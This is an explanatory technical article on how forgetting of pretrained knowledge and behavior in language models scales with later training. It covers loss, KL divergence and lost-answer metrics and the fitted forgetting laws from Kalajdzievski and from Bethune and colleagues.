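# How forgetting of pretrained knowledge and behavior scales with the amount of later training

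## Pretraining, later training and the problem of forgetting

A language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a broad collection of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Everything after that is later training, which may adapt the model to a special field, teach it to follow instructions or reward it for solving problems. Each stage changes the weights left by the previous one, which can damage what the model knew or did before. Researchers call this damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is sudden and severe.

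### How a model learns to predict text

A model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of this number over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of 0.

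Instella-MoE, an open model, has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of about 11.8. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, show the loss dropping sharply early on and then slowly falling to roughly 1.7 by the end of pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens. That is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 18% each time. Loss is also the most common measure of forgetting. Researchers measure how much it rises on ordinary text between the start and end of later training.

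Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer runs the model on a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and works out for every weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Most current recipes use a refinement of this rule, the AdamW optimizer, which divides each slope by its recent typical size. The learning rate is then roughly the distance a weight moves in one step. The number of training tokens is the batch size in tokens times the number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on models that run text through the same layers several times, describes a pretraining run of 100,000 steps with 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 210 billion tokens in total.

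The learning rate usually climbs from near zero over the first few thousand steps of a run, stays high for a while and then decays, often to a tenth of its peak or less. Large updates make fast progress but keep the weights jittering around a good solution, and small updates at the end let them settle. Developers sometimes leave this decay until after pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models. For all but the smallest, the team held the rate at its peak until pretraining ended, averaged several late copies of the weights, and left the actual decay to the next stage, which begins by raising the rate to the same peak again. Later training can therefore start with updates as large as any in pretraining or hundreds of times smaller, and the token count alone isn't enough to tell which.

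### What comes after pretraining

Continued pretraining keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Developers may use it to teach a model about law or to improve its Japanese. They may also use it to train on better data near the end of the run, a stage they usually call mid-training. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and then on about 1.9 trillion more, with a larger share of long documents, reasoning and code.

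Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples, typically a request with a good answer. The loss is usually computed only on the answer's tokens. In practice, the distinction between SFT and continued pretraining is blurry. The "mid-training" in *Closing the Loop* is effectively SFT, because it uses instructions and responses and computes the loss only on the responses. It uses about 100 billion tokens, nearly half as many as that model's pretraining.

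In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy supplied ones. A checking program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In one stage of Instella-MoE's training, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 requests at every step. The K2 Team's largest models also acted in simulated settings, using a search engine or talking to a simulated customer, before a verifier scored the outcome.

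The main stages of Instella-MoE's training show how unequal these doses are. Percentages give the share of pretraining tokens.

| Stage | Material | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Continued pretraining: math, code, science | about 100 billion tokens (1.4%) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Continued pretraining: long documents | about 194 billion tokens (2.7%) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
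| Continued pretraining: math and code again | about 20 billion tokens (0.3%) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples, two passes | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Preference tuning on better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| RL on following instructions | 29,800 requests, 1,400 steps | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The peak learning rate in RL was 400 times lower than in pretraining, so a token of RL and a token of continued pretraining are very different amounts of training, even apart from their content.

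### Why later training can damage earlier abilities

A neural network uses the same weights to complete a line of Python, a French sentence and a date in history, so a change that improves one prediction disturbs others. The loss in later training covers only the new data. Suppose that changing one weight would slightly improve the model's legal prose but ruin its Python. If the new data contains no Python, the computed slope of the loss reflects only the gain in legal prose, so training changes the weight anyway.

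Simple calculus makes this more exact. Write g_old for the list of slopes that the old text would give and g_new for the slopes from the new text. After one small step on the new text alone, by the plain rule above, the loss on the old text changes by approximately

−(learning rate) × (g_old · g_new)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. If the slopes mostly agree, the sum is positive and the old loss falls too. This is backward transfer, the opposite of forgetting. If they mostly conflict, the old loss rises. The formula covers only a single small step; over thousands of steps the slopes themselves change, and damage that was negligible at first can build up.

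*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sequential training, describes the resulting tension as between plasticity, the capacity to learn new tasks, and stability, the retention of old ones. It treats the usual series of SFT and RL stages as an example, since each stage may erode what earlier ones established.

The problem predates language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the old facts fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by the fifteenth round. People in a comparable experiment with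 word pairs had forgotten gradually. Specialists already knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but not that the loss could be this severe. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similarly rapid loss in networks that learned items one after another. None of the variants Ratcliff tried solved the problem, including one with memories learned beforehand.

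These results don't show how much a modern model will forget. The researchers scored strictly, counting an old answer as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, and some networks that failed this test could relearn the old material very quickly. More importantly, McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned almost nothing before the experiment began. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain and found that catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning. New examples resembled what the network had already learned and so disturbed it less. Ratcliff's negative result suggests that prior learning gives this protection only if it captures regularities that the new material shares. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of text plausibly captures such regularities for a language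 model, at least where the new text resembles the old.

Models can forget despite plausible protections, as Instella-MoE did in its long-document stage. Before that stage, the model solved 77.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. Liu and colleagues then trained it on 194 billion tokens of long-document material to raise the amount of text it could take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Its GSM8K score fell to 62.8%, and its score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell from 59.9% to 55.0%, even though the training mixture included material meant to limit forgetting. Training on about 20 billion more tokens, rich in math and code, raised the two scores to 81.5% and 65.7%, higher than before the long-document stage, but somewhat weakened the long-document skill the model had just acquired.

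This measurement doesn't isolate forgetting, because the long-document stage also changed how the model encodes the position of each token. The repair material also included synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so part of the rebound is probably new learning. Even so, the long-document stage, which was 2.7% as long as pretraining, removed nearly a fifth of the model's score on one test, far less than the total erasure seen in 1989. The repair stage was a tenth as long as the long-document stage and more than restored the score.

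### From a thousandth to an equal amount

To say how forgetting grows, researchers need a curve, and the curve they most often try in this field is a power law. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

y = a × x^b

In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by the same factor wherever on the curve one starts. For example, the K2 Team's rule in *K2-Horizon* is that the best learning rate varies roughly as the number of weights to the power −1/2, so a model with four times as many weights needs about half the rate. The team accordingly trained the 7-billion-weight model at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the 32-billion-weight model at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Power laws became a standard tool for language models after 2020, when, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) recounts, Kaplan and colleagues showed that performance follows them as model size, data and computation grow.

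Fitting such a curve to forgetting could help estimate how much pretrained knowledge and behavior remains as later training grows from a thousandth of the amount of pretraining to an equal amount, and whether there is a ratio at which later training has overwritten it.

Some people expect humanlike behavior learned from human text to survive later training because pretraining is much larger. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that today's assistants are largely humanlike characters that models learned to simulate in pretraining, but they expect a massive expansion of later training to make models less like their pretrained versions.

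How fast forgetting grows depends strongly on the exponent b. Increasing later training from a thousandth of the amount of pretraining to an equal amount multiplies it by 1,000. If the rise in loss followed a power law, it would grow 1,000-fold with an exponent of 1, about 32-fold with 0.5, and about twofold with 0.1. None of these curves has a natural threshold, so an overwriting ratio would have to appear as a departure from the power law or be set by choosing how much loss counts as overwritten.

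The amount of pretraining, the other half of the ratio, also varies between models. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites roughly 20 tokens per weight as the best use of a given training budget, and notes that recent commercial models have used hundreds or thousands. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model had about 3,000. Later training equal to a tenth of pretraining would mean 2 tokens per weight for a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and 300 for K2-Horizon.

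## What counts as forgetting: higher loss, changed predictions and lost answers

How much a model has forgotten depends on the metric. Researchers mostly use four: the rise in pretraining loss, the distance between the new and original models' predictions, the fall in average benchmark accuracy, and the share of questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, separates capability metrics from distance metrics. Capability metrics, such as loss and accuracy, compare a model's predictions with the right answers, while distance metrics, such as KL divergence, compare them with another model's predictions. A model's predictions can change a lot without getting worse on average, so the two kinds of metric often give different results.

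### The rise in pretraining loss

The simplest of the four is the rise in loss on pretraining text during later training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss as a proxy for general knowledge. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also measures forgetting by the pretraining loss of the fine-tuned model. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.7, about where Instella-MoE finished pretraining, is a perplexity of 5.5, as if the model were choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to any loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, so in this example perplexity would rise to 6.0.

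Loss suits curve fitting because it changes smoothly. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses perplexity for its controlled experiments because perplexity is less noisy than accuracy and often a better guide to the quality of small models. The point about small models is important because most experiments that vary size and training length use them.

During pretraining, loss seems to track what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models pretrained on the same data to the same loss had equal capabilities, even when their sizes, architectures and tokenizers differed. Later training changes the data, so a fine-tuned model whose loss has risen to 1.8 may not have the same abilities as a model that stopped pretraining at 1.8.

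### Restating the rise as pretraining undone

A rise of 0.01 in loss is hard to interpret by itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rise as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 90% means that fine-tuning has raised the model's pretraining loss to what it would have been after pretraining on 10% fewer tokens. The measure is named for compute because, for a model of fixed size, pretraining compute is proportional to the number of tokens.

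The conversion needs a curve of loss against pretraining tokens. A common form, which Bethune and colleagues quote, is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of pretraining tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. For a given model only the last term depends on tokens. Call its value at the end of pretraining R. If later training raises the loss by Δ, the multiplier is

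m = (1 + Δ/R)^(−1/β)

Suppose β is 0.3 and the loss rises by 0.01. If R is 0.5, m is 94%, so later training has undone 6% of pretraining. If R is 0.1, m is 73%, and it has undone 27%. On this curve, lowering R from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 210 times as many tokens, or roughly 4,000 tokens per weight instead of 20. The same rise in loss therefore undoes a much larger share of pretraining in a heavily pretrained model, because the last tokens of its pretraining lowered the loss so little. Any estimate of an overwriting ratio in these units has to account for this.

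The multiplier also doesn't show what the model lost. A model at 73% may have lost much of its Spanish and none of its English, while the shorter pretraining run would have left it slightly worse at both languages. So 73% doesn't mean the model forgot the final 27% of its pretraining text in particular.

### Distance from the original model's predictions

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, keeps the usual loss calculation but changes the target. In place of the token that really comes next, the tuned model has to predict the token that the original model would have predicted. This cross-entropy starts above zero, since the original model doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1. KL divergence is a close relative that does start at zero. At each position in a text it is

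KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the new model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions.

The rise in ordinary loss turns out to be almost the same sum. If d(v) is how often token v really comes next, the expected rise is

loss rise = Σ d(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

The rise in loss and the KL divergence differ only in the weights used for averaging. They agree if the original model's probabilities were exactly right or if the original model wrote the test text. Marek and colleagues rely on the second case, using the rise in loss on samples from the original model to estimate the KL divergence.

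On human text, a model's loss can improve even as its KL divergence from the original model indicates forgetting. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and A comes next 80% of the time. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6, and later training raises that to 0.8. The expected loss falls from 0.59 to 0.50, but the KL divergence between the two models is 0.10, which counts as forgetting by that measure. Comparing only the most probable token would show no change, since both models pick A.

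Kalajdzievski gives three arguments for comparing a tuned model's predictions with the original's. First, the original may have been bad at the test material, so it had little to lose. Second, gains on part of the material can hide losses on the rest. Third, where the original gave the true token a low probability, tuning may leave that probability low while changing which token the model ranks highest. These are good reasons to want a distance metric, but KL divergence doesn't measure damage alone, since it also rises when tuning corrects an error.

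KL is also hard to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was roughly the square root of KL times a factor between 0.13 and 0.57, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that the most probable token had changed at anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was much easier to interpret because the share of changed positions was typically 1.05 times its value.

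These copies had not gone through later training. The conversion factors may not apply to models that have, because later training pushes predictions in a chosen direction, whereas compression narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about as often as it widened it. The warning about comparing KL values across different texts very likely does apply to those models.

### Average accuracy and lost answers

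Benchmark accuracy is the most familiar measure, but its change is a net figure. Let F be the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and G the share that go from wrong to right. Then

change in accuracy = G − F

In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%. But 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, which implies that about 2.6% went from wrong to right.

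Kalajdzievski found a much wider gap between accuracy and agreement. After 200 steps of instruction tuning on 6,400 examples, Llama 2 7B chat's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 52.0% on the harder questions of ARC, a multiple-choice science test. But the tuned model gave the same answer as the original model only 67.2% of the time.

On some of the other 32.8% of questions, the answer may have changed from one wrong option to another, although Kalajdzievski treats them all as questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The three percentages therefore give only a range for the lost answers. If every changed answer was right either before or after, the model lost correct answers on about 17% of the questions and gained them on about 15%. If no wrong answer became right, it lost only 2.1%, and all the other changes were between wrong options. The result is strong evidence that the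 model's behavior had shifted, but it provides only weak evidence about how much the model could no longer do.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) use F as their main measure in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They argue that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, because facts aren't interchangeable. On a coding model, F was substantially larger than the ordinary drop in accuracy. Using F moved some subjects from "low" forgetting to "moderate", which they define as 10% to 20% of questions.

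Such figures depend on the denominator. F is a share of all questions, but some researchers divide by the number of questions the model originally answered correctly. Kalajdzievski gave the same chat model 50 harmful requests, and it refused 32. A version tuned on instructions refused 16, all of them among the original 32. The loss is 32% of all requests, or 50% of the earlier refusals.

Even question-by-question scoring covers only what the benchmark tests. In *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), further training on legal data barely changed an 80-billion-weight Qwen model's scores for knowledge and instruction following (+0.4% and +0.7%, relative to their starting values), but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning left a Llama model's accuracy on the easier ARC questions unchanged at 82.2% but raised its stated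 confidence in its answers from 49.2% to 90.4%. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can appear to make a model either safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the grader.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Many knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so some apparent losses are lucky guesses that later went wrong. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. Someone who guesses this way is wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so the share of answers that were right by luck is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. A lucky answer becomes an apparent loss if the model gets that question wrong after later training:

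chance losses = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Corrected forgetting is F minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative.

On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, F is at least 10%, and exactly 10% if no wrong answer became right. Lucky guesses made up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the earlier answers. Since 30% of the later answers are wrong, chance accounts for 6.7% × 0.3 = 2 percentage points of F, which leaves corrected forgetting of 8% if F is 10%. Harmon and colleagues put the result for this example at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

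This allowance for lucky guesses may still be too small. Multiplying by 30% assumes that, after the later training, the model finds the questions it once guessed at no harder than the others. If it were still guessing on all of them, it would miss three quarters, and chance would account for 6.7% × 0.75 = 5%.

The same reasoning gives an identical correction for gained answers, so correcting for guessing lowers forgetting and backward transfer by the same amount. The net change in accuracy stays the same unless one of them reaches zero. The formulas also limit forgetting to the share of answers the model knew. A model that scores 80% with four options knows about 73% of the answers, so forgetting 8% of all answers means losing about 11% of what it knew.

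As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran every test with at least three random seeds and made a second count using only questions on which two runs agreed. The two counts rose and fell together across subjects. This supports using the correction to compare subjects and models, but it doesn't confirm the exact level the correction gives for any one of them.

### Where perplexity and behavior part ways

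Perplexity can improve while a model's abilities fall sharply. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes over 100 recently revised Wikipedia pages. Perplexity fell quickly and then leveled off. Recall of facts from the pages peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes, then fell to 20–23%. Accuracy on unrelated questions about general knowledge and social situations dropped from 50% to below 30% within ten passes and did not recover.

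The perplexity in this experiment measured progress on the new text. The result shows that a falling training loss is no evidence of retention, but it leaves open whether the loss on a broad sample of old text would have revealed the damage. Some of the drop may also reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. Mousavi and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on plain documents, then scored its multiple-choice answers by searching for the first valid letter. A model that had stopped answering with a letter would score badly even if it knew the answers.

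*Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that a model's perplexity was no worse on text from early in its pretraining than on later text, which suggests no forgetting. But showing the model earlier text again improved its performance, which the paper takes as indirect evidence that the model had forgotten something perplexity didn't capture. This is only suggestive, because repetition could help for other reasons.

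Perplexity can also get worse while behavior improves. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked models through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As training went on, the models assigned less and less probability to the original model's solutions, whether right or wrong. Over the same training, accuracy rose on problems that the original model already tended to solve and fell on those it rarely solved. Because the original model wrote the solutions, their rising perplexity is in effect a sampled KL divergence. It reflects a large change from earlier behavior, only part of which is a loss of ability.

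Loss can rise even when a model has forgotten nothing. Marek and colleagues point out that a model trained on two collections of text would have nothing to indicate which kind was coming, and its measured pretraining loss would go up as a result. To avoid this, they put a marker at the start of every text to identify its collection.

Accuracy has a similar weakness. Harmon and colleagues saw what looked like severe forgetting when they gave specialized models a bare question in chat format, but much of it disappeared when they put a few worked examples before the question. Some coding models had put correct answers inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't find them. A lost answer means that the model failed to produce it under one particular prompt, but doesn't establish whether the model still holds the information. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*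 (2026) therefore tracks a model's internal representations as well as its loss.

### Which measure suits which question

The rise in pretraining loss is the best measure of forgetting for a curve that covers many model sizes and training lengths. It is smooth, and the compute multiplier expresses it in terms of pretraining compute, if you also state how long the model was pretrained.

Much of the behavior a model learns in pretraining, such as tone or a humanlike manner, has no right answer to score it against. A better test of whether the behavior has changed is to compare the model's predictions before and after later training, using KL divergence or total variation on the kind of text where the behavior would appear. A small KL divergence on encyclopedia articles is poor evidence that a model still talks to people in the same way.

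For a specific body of knowledge, or a set of requests a model should refuse, the right measure of forgetting is the number of items lost, counted over several runs and corrected for guessing if the test is multiple-choice. Average accuracy is enough for choosing between two versions of a model when only the total score matters.

Anyone stating an overwriting ratio would also have to say which measure of forgetting it uses. The amount of later training that changes a third of a model's answers may barely change its accuracy, as happened with Llama 2 on ARC after only 200 steps.

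## Laws fitted to the number of later steps and tokens

Two papers have fitted detailed equations to forgetting in language models. Kalajdzievski's equation uses the number of later training steps, while the one from Bethune and colleagues uses the number of unique tokens available for that training. Both fit their own data closely, but as training gets longer, Kalajdzievski's curve approaches a ceiling while the other keeps rising.

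### Steps, tuned weights and a ceiling

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned one model, Llama 2 7B chat, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition is the product of two matrices, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 8, the addition has 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Raising the rank trains more weights without changing the underlying model. Kalajdzievski used six ranks from 8 to 256, which gave about 20 million to 640 million trainable weights across the model.

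Each run lasted 260 steps and used each example once. The examples came from OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or from news articles published after the model's training. A run covered at most 4.3 million tokens, about two millionths of the roughly 2 trillion used to pretrain Llama 2. The measure of forgetting was the cross-entropy between the tuned model's predictions and the original model's on encyclopedia text.

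Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new text fell:

forgetting = s − c × (loss on new text)

The slope c was 1.73 on OpenOrca and 1.06 on the news, so each 0.1 drop in the new loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 more on the news. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variance in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news. Runs at different ranks fell close to the same line, which suggests the low-rank runs forgot less mainly because they had learned less. Kalajdzievski concludes that, for a given level of performance on the new text, neither stopping early nor tuning fewer weights avoids forgetting.

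The second equation replaces the new loss with the things a developer controls:

forgetting = C − k × [(a/P)^α + (b/t)^β]^ρ

P is the number of trainable weights and t is the number of steps. The constants a and b set the scales for P and t, α and β set how quickly the corresponding terms shrink, ρ adjusts the sum of the two terms nonlinearly, and k converts the result into units of cross-entropy. As P and t grow, the bracket shrinks toward zero and forgetting approaches its ceiling, C.

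The ceiling comes from the straight line. Kalajdzievski's fit gives the loss on OpenOrca a floor of 0.61, below which no amount of tuning can push it. Putting that floor into the line gives C = 2.05 − 1.73 × 0.61, or about 0.99. The same calculation for the news gives 1.08. With the published constants for OpenOrca, the equation predicts the following at rank 8:

| Steps | Predicted forgetting |
|---|---|
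| 50 | 0.71 |
| 260 | 0.87 |
| 2,600 | 0.95 |
| 26,000 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.99 |

Going from 260 to 2,600 steps closes about two thirds of the remaining gap. Tuning more weights has a weaker effect. At step 260, the predicted value for rank 256 is 0.92, which rank 8 would reach after about 740 steps. Training 32 times as many weights therefore has about the same effect as training for 2.8 times as many steps.

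Only the first two rows of the table lie within the data, and I would put little weight on the rest.

The ceiling follows from the kind of curve Kalajdzievski chose, and 260 steps are too few to tell a curve that levels off from one that keeps climbing slowly. Kalajdzievski left the first 50 steps out of the fit, and at step 5 the equation gives a negative cross-entropy, which is impossible.

Kalajdzievski also tried both equations on other ways of tuning the model with OpenOrca, including much higher LoRA ranks, full fine-tuning, tuning only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains only about 1.1 million weights. The straight line accounted for just 19% of the variance and underestimated forgetting for IA3 and the top three layers. The equation in steps and weights accounted for 87%. How well a model has learned the new text therefore predicts forgetting well within one method but poorly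 across methods.

### Unique tokens and model size

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models of their own, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on roughly 100 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned all the weights on text from 12 domains, such as Wikipedia, computer code and legal opinions. For each domain they tried five dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of replay, meaning pretraining text mixed into the later training. That made 1,500 runs. Their equation for the rise in pretraining loss is

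loss rise = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

- D is the number of unique tokens in the later dataset, and β sets how fast forgetting grows with it.
- N is the number of weights in the whole model, and α sets how fast forgetting shrinks as models get larger.
- p is the share of replay, from 0 to 1, and B sets how strongly replay protects the model.
- A sets the overall scale for a domain.
- E is a fixed rise that depends on neither the amount of data nor the size of the model.

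N here is the size of the model, whereas P in Kalajdzievski's equation is the number of weights tuned. Kalajdzievski's result that tuning more of a given model's weights increased forgetting is therefore compatible with the result here that using a larger model reduced it.

D is in the numerator because a model with more new text trains for longer before it stops improving, and so drifts further from where it started. E is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which had fallen to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining before they raised it to a thirtieth and held it there. Even training on more pretraining text at that rate would undo some of the benefit of the final decay, so E reflects the harm from restarting training, whatever the new text is.

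For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. With 30 million tokens and no replay, D^β is about 175. For the 41-million-weight model, N^α is about 430,000, so the first term is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 = 0.62 and the total rise is 0.68, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity. For the 1.27-billion-weight model, N^α is about 5.5 million, so the first term is only 0.05 and the total rise is 0.11, more than half of which is the constant E.

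The constants vary widely between domains, with β ranging from 0.10 to 0.48 and α from 0.32 to 0.81. The table shows the equation's predictions for five domains, again with 30 million tokens and no replay. The published constants are rounded, so the predicted rises could be off by about a fifth.

| Later text | α | β | Tenfold data multiplies the first term by | Rise at 41 million weights | Rise at 1.27 billion weights |
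|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| arXiv papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Math exercises (DM Mathematics) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.81 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

For the smallest model, training on math exercises causes about ten times as much forgetting as training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bethune and colleagues note that text unlike the pretraining data causes more forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of models with up to 1.4 billion weights, offers a possible mechanism, locating most forgetting in the output weights for tokens that rarely occur in the new text. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of an absent token and never raises it. The gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimizer rescales them into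 full-sized updates. This would fit the table, since math exercises probably use only a small part of the vocabulary, but nobody has tested it on these runs.

Even at the top of the range, ten times the data produces only about three times the damage, but the equation sets no limit on the damage as D grows. For the smallest model on arXiv papers, it predicts a rise in loss of 1.3 with 300 million tokens and 2.5 with 3 billion. Guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in these models' vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4, so the curve presumably has to bend at some point, though the experiments stopped far short of showing where.

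### What D counts

D is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning dataset, not the number processed in later training. Each fine-tuning run lasted 12,000 steps and went over its dataset repeatedly, so the smallest model processed about 390 million tokens whether the dataset held 300,000 or 30 million. The loss on held-out new text fell at first, then rose as the model memorized its examples. Bethune and colleagues took their measurements where this loss was lowest. In one run with 1% replay, that point came after about 1,800 steps, or 59 million tokens, which is roughly two passes over even the largest dataset.

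The equation therefore estimates how much a model will have forgotten if a developer has D tokens of new text and stops training at the best moment. It doesn't describe how forgetting changes as one model continues training, because pretraining loss kept rising after the best moment while D, by definition, stayed the same. Replacing D with the number of tokens processed gives an estimate with no experimental support.

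The datasets were also much smaller than the pretraining data. Thirty million tokens is 0.6% of what the smallest model was pretrained on and 0.03% of what the largest was. Still, on arXiv papers, the smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress.

### How good the fit is

Bethune and colleagues report a mean error of 0.49%, measured as a percentage of the whole pretraining loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. If the loss is around 3, the typical error is about 0.015, which is 2% of a 0.68 rise in loss but 13% of a 0.11 rise. A small percentage is not hard to achieve on this measure, since even an equation that left out the starting loss had an error of 1.05%.

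The extrapolation test is better evidence. Bethune and colleagues refitted the equation using only models with up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens. They then predicted the loss of the two larger models on 9 million and 30 million tokens, with a mean error of 0.83%. The equation therefore stayed accurate when the data grew tenfold and the models grew nearly fourfold. But continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens would use more than 3,000 times as many tokens as their largest dataset.

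The effect of model size is harder to interpret because the larger models also had more pretraining, and the equation has no term for the length of pretraining. The advantage of large models is also not universal, as Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of the capabilities they tested.

### A longer curve

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fitted no equation, but their runs were long enough to say something about the ceiling. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, about 1% of its pretraining, and measured its average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. When they tuned all the weights, the scores were:

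| Python tokens | Average accuracy on old tests |
|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 62.5% |
| 1 billion | 62.5% |
| 2 billion | 61.6% |
| 4 billion | 59.9% |
| 8 billion | 58.3% |
| 16 billion | 55.1% |
| 20 billion | 54.5% |

Doubling the data from 4 to 8 billion tokens lowered the score by 1.6 points, and doubling it again lowered it by another 3.2. Forgetting showed no sign of reaching a ceiling, even though the longest run had about 25,000 steps, nearly 100 times as many as Kalajdzievski's. The comparison is loose because the measures, the optimizers and the size of each step all differed, but it is evidence against applying Kalajdzievski's ceiling to continued pretraining.

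The same paper shows that token count is a poor predictor of forgetting across different kinds of later training. A single pass over 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers lowered the average to 59.5%, slightly below the score after 4 billion tokens of plain Python, and 16 passes lowered it to 41.4%. Part of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from the learning rate, since the best rate for the questions and answers was five times the one Biderman and colleagues used for plain Python.

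### Does tuning fewer weights reduce forgetting?

In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the average score on tests of pretrained abilities was 63.5% with LoRA at rank 16, 61.7% at rank 256 and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA also learned less. On HumanEval, a programming test, it solved 16.2% of the problems at rank 16 and 22.4% at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

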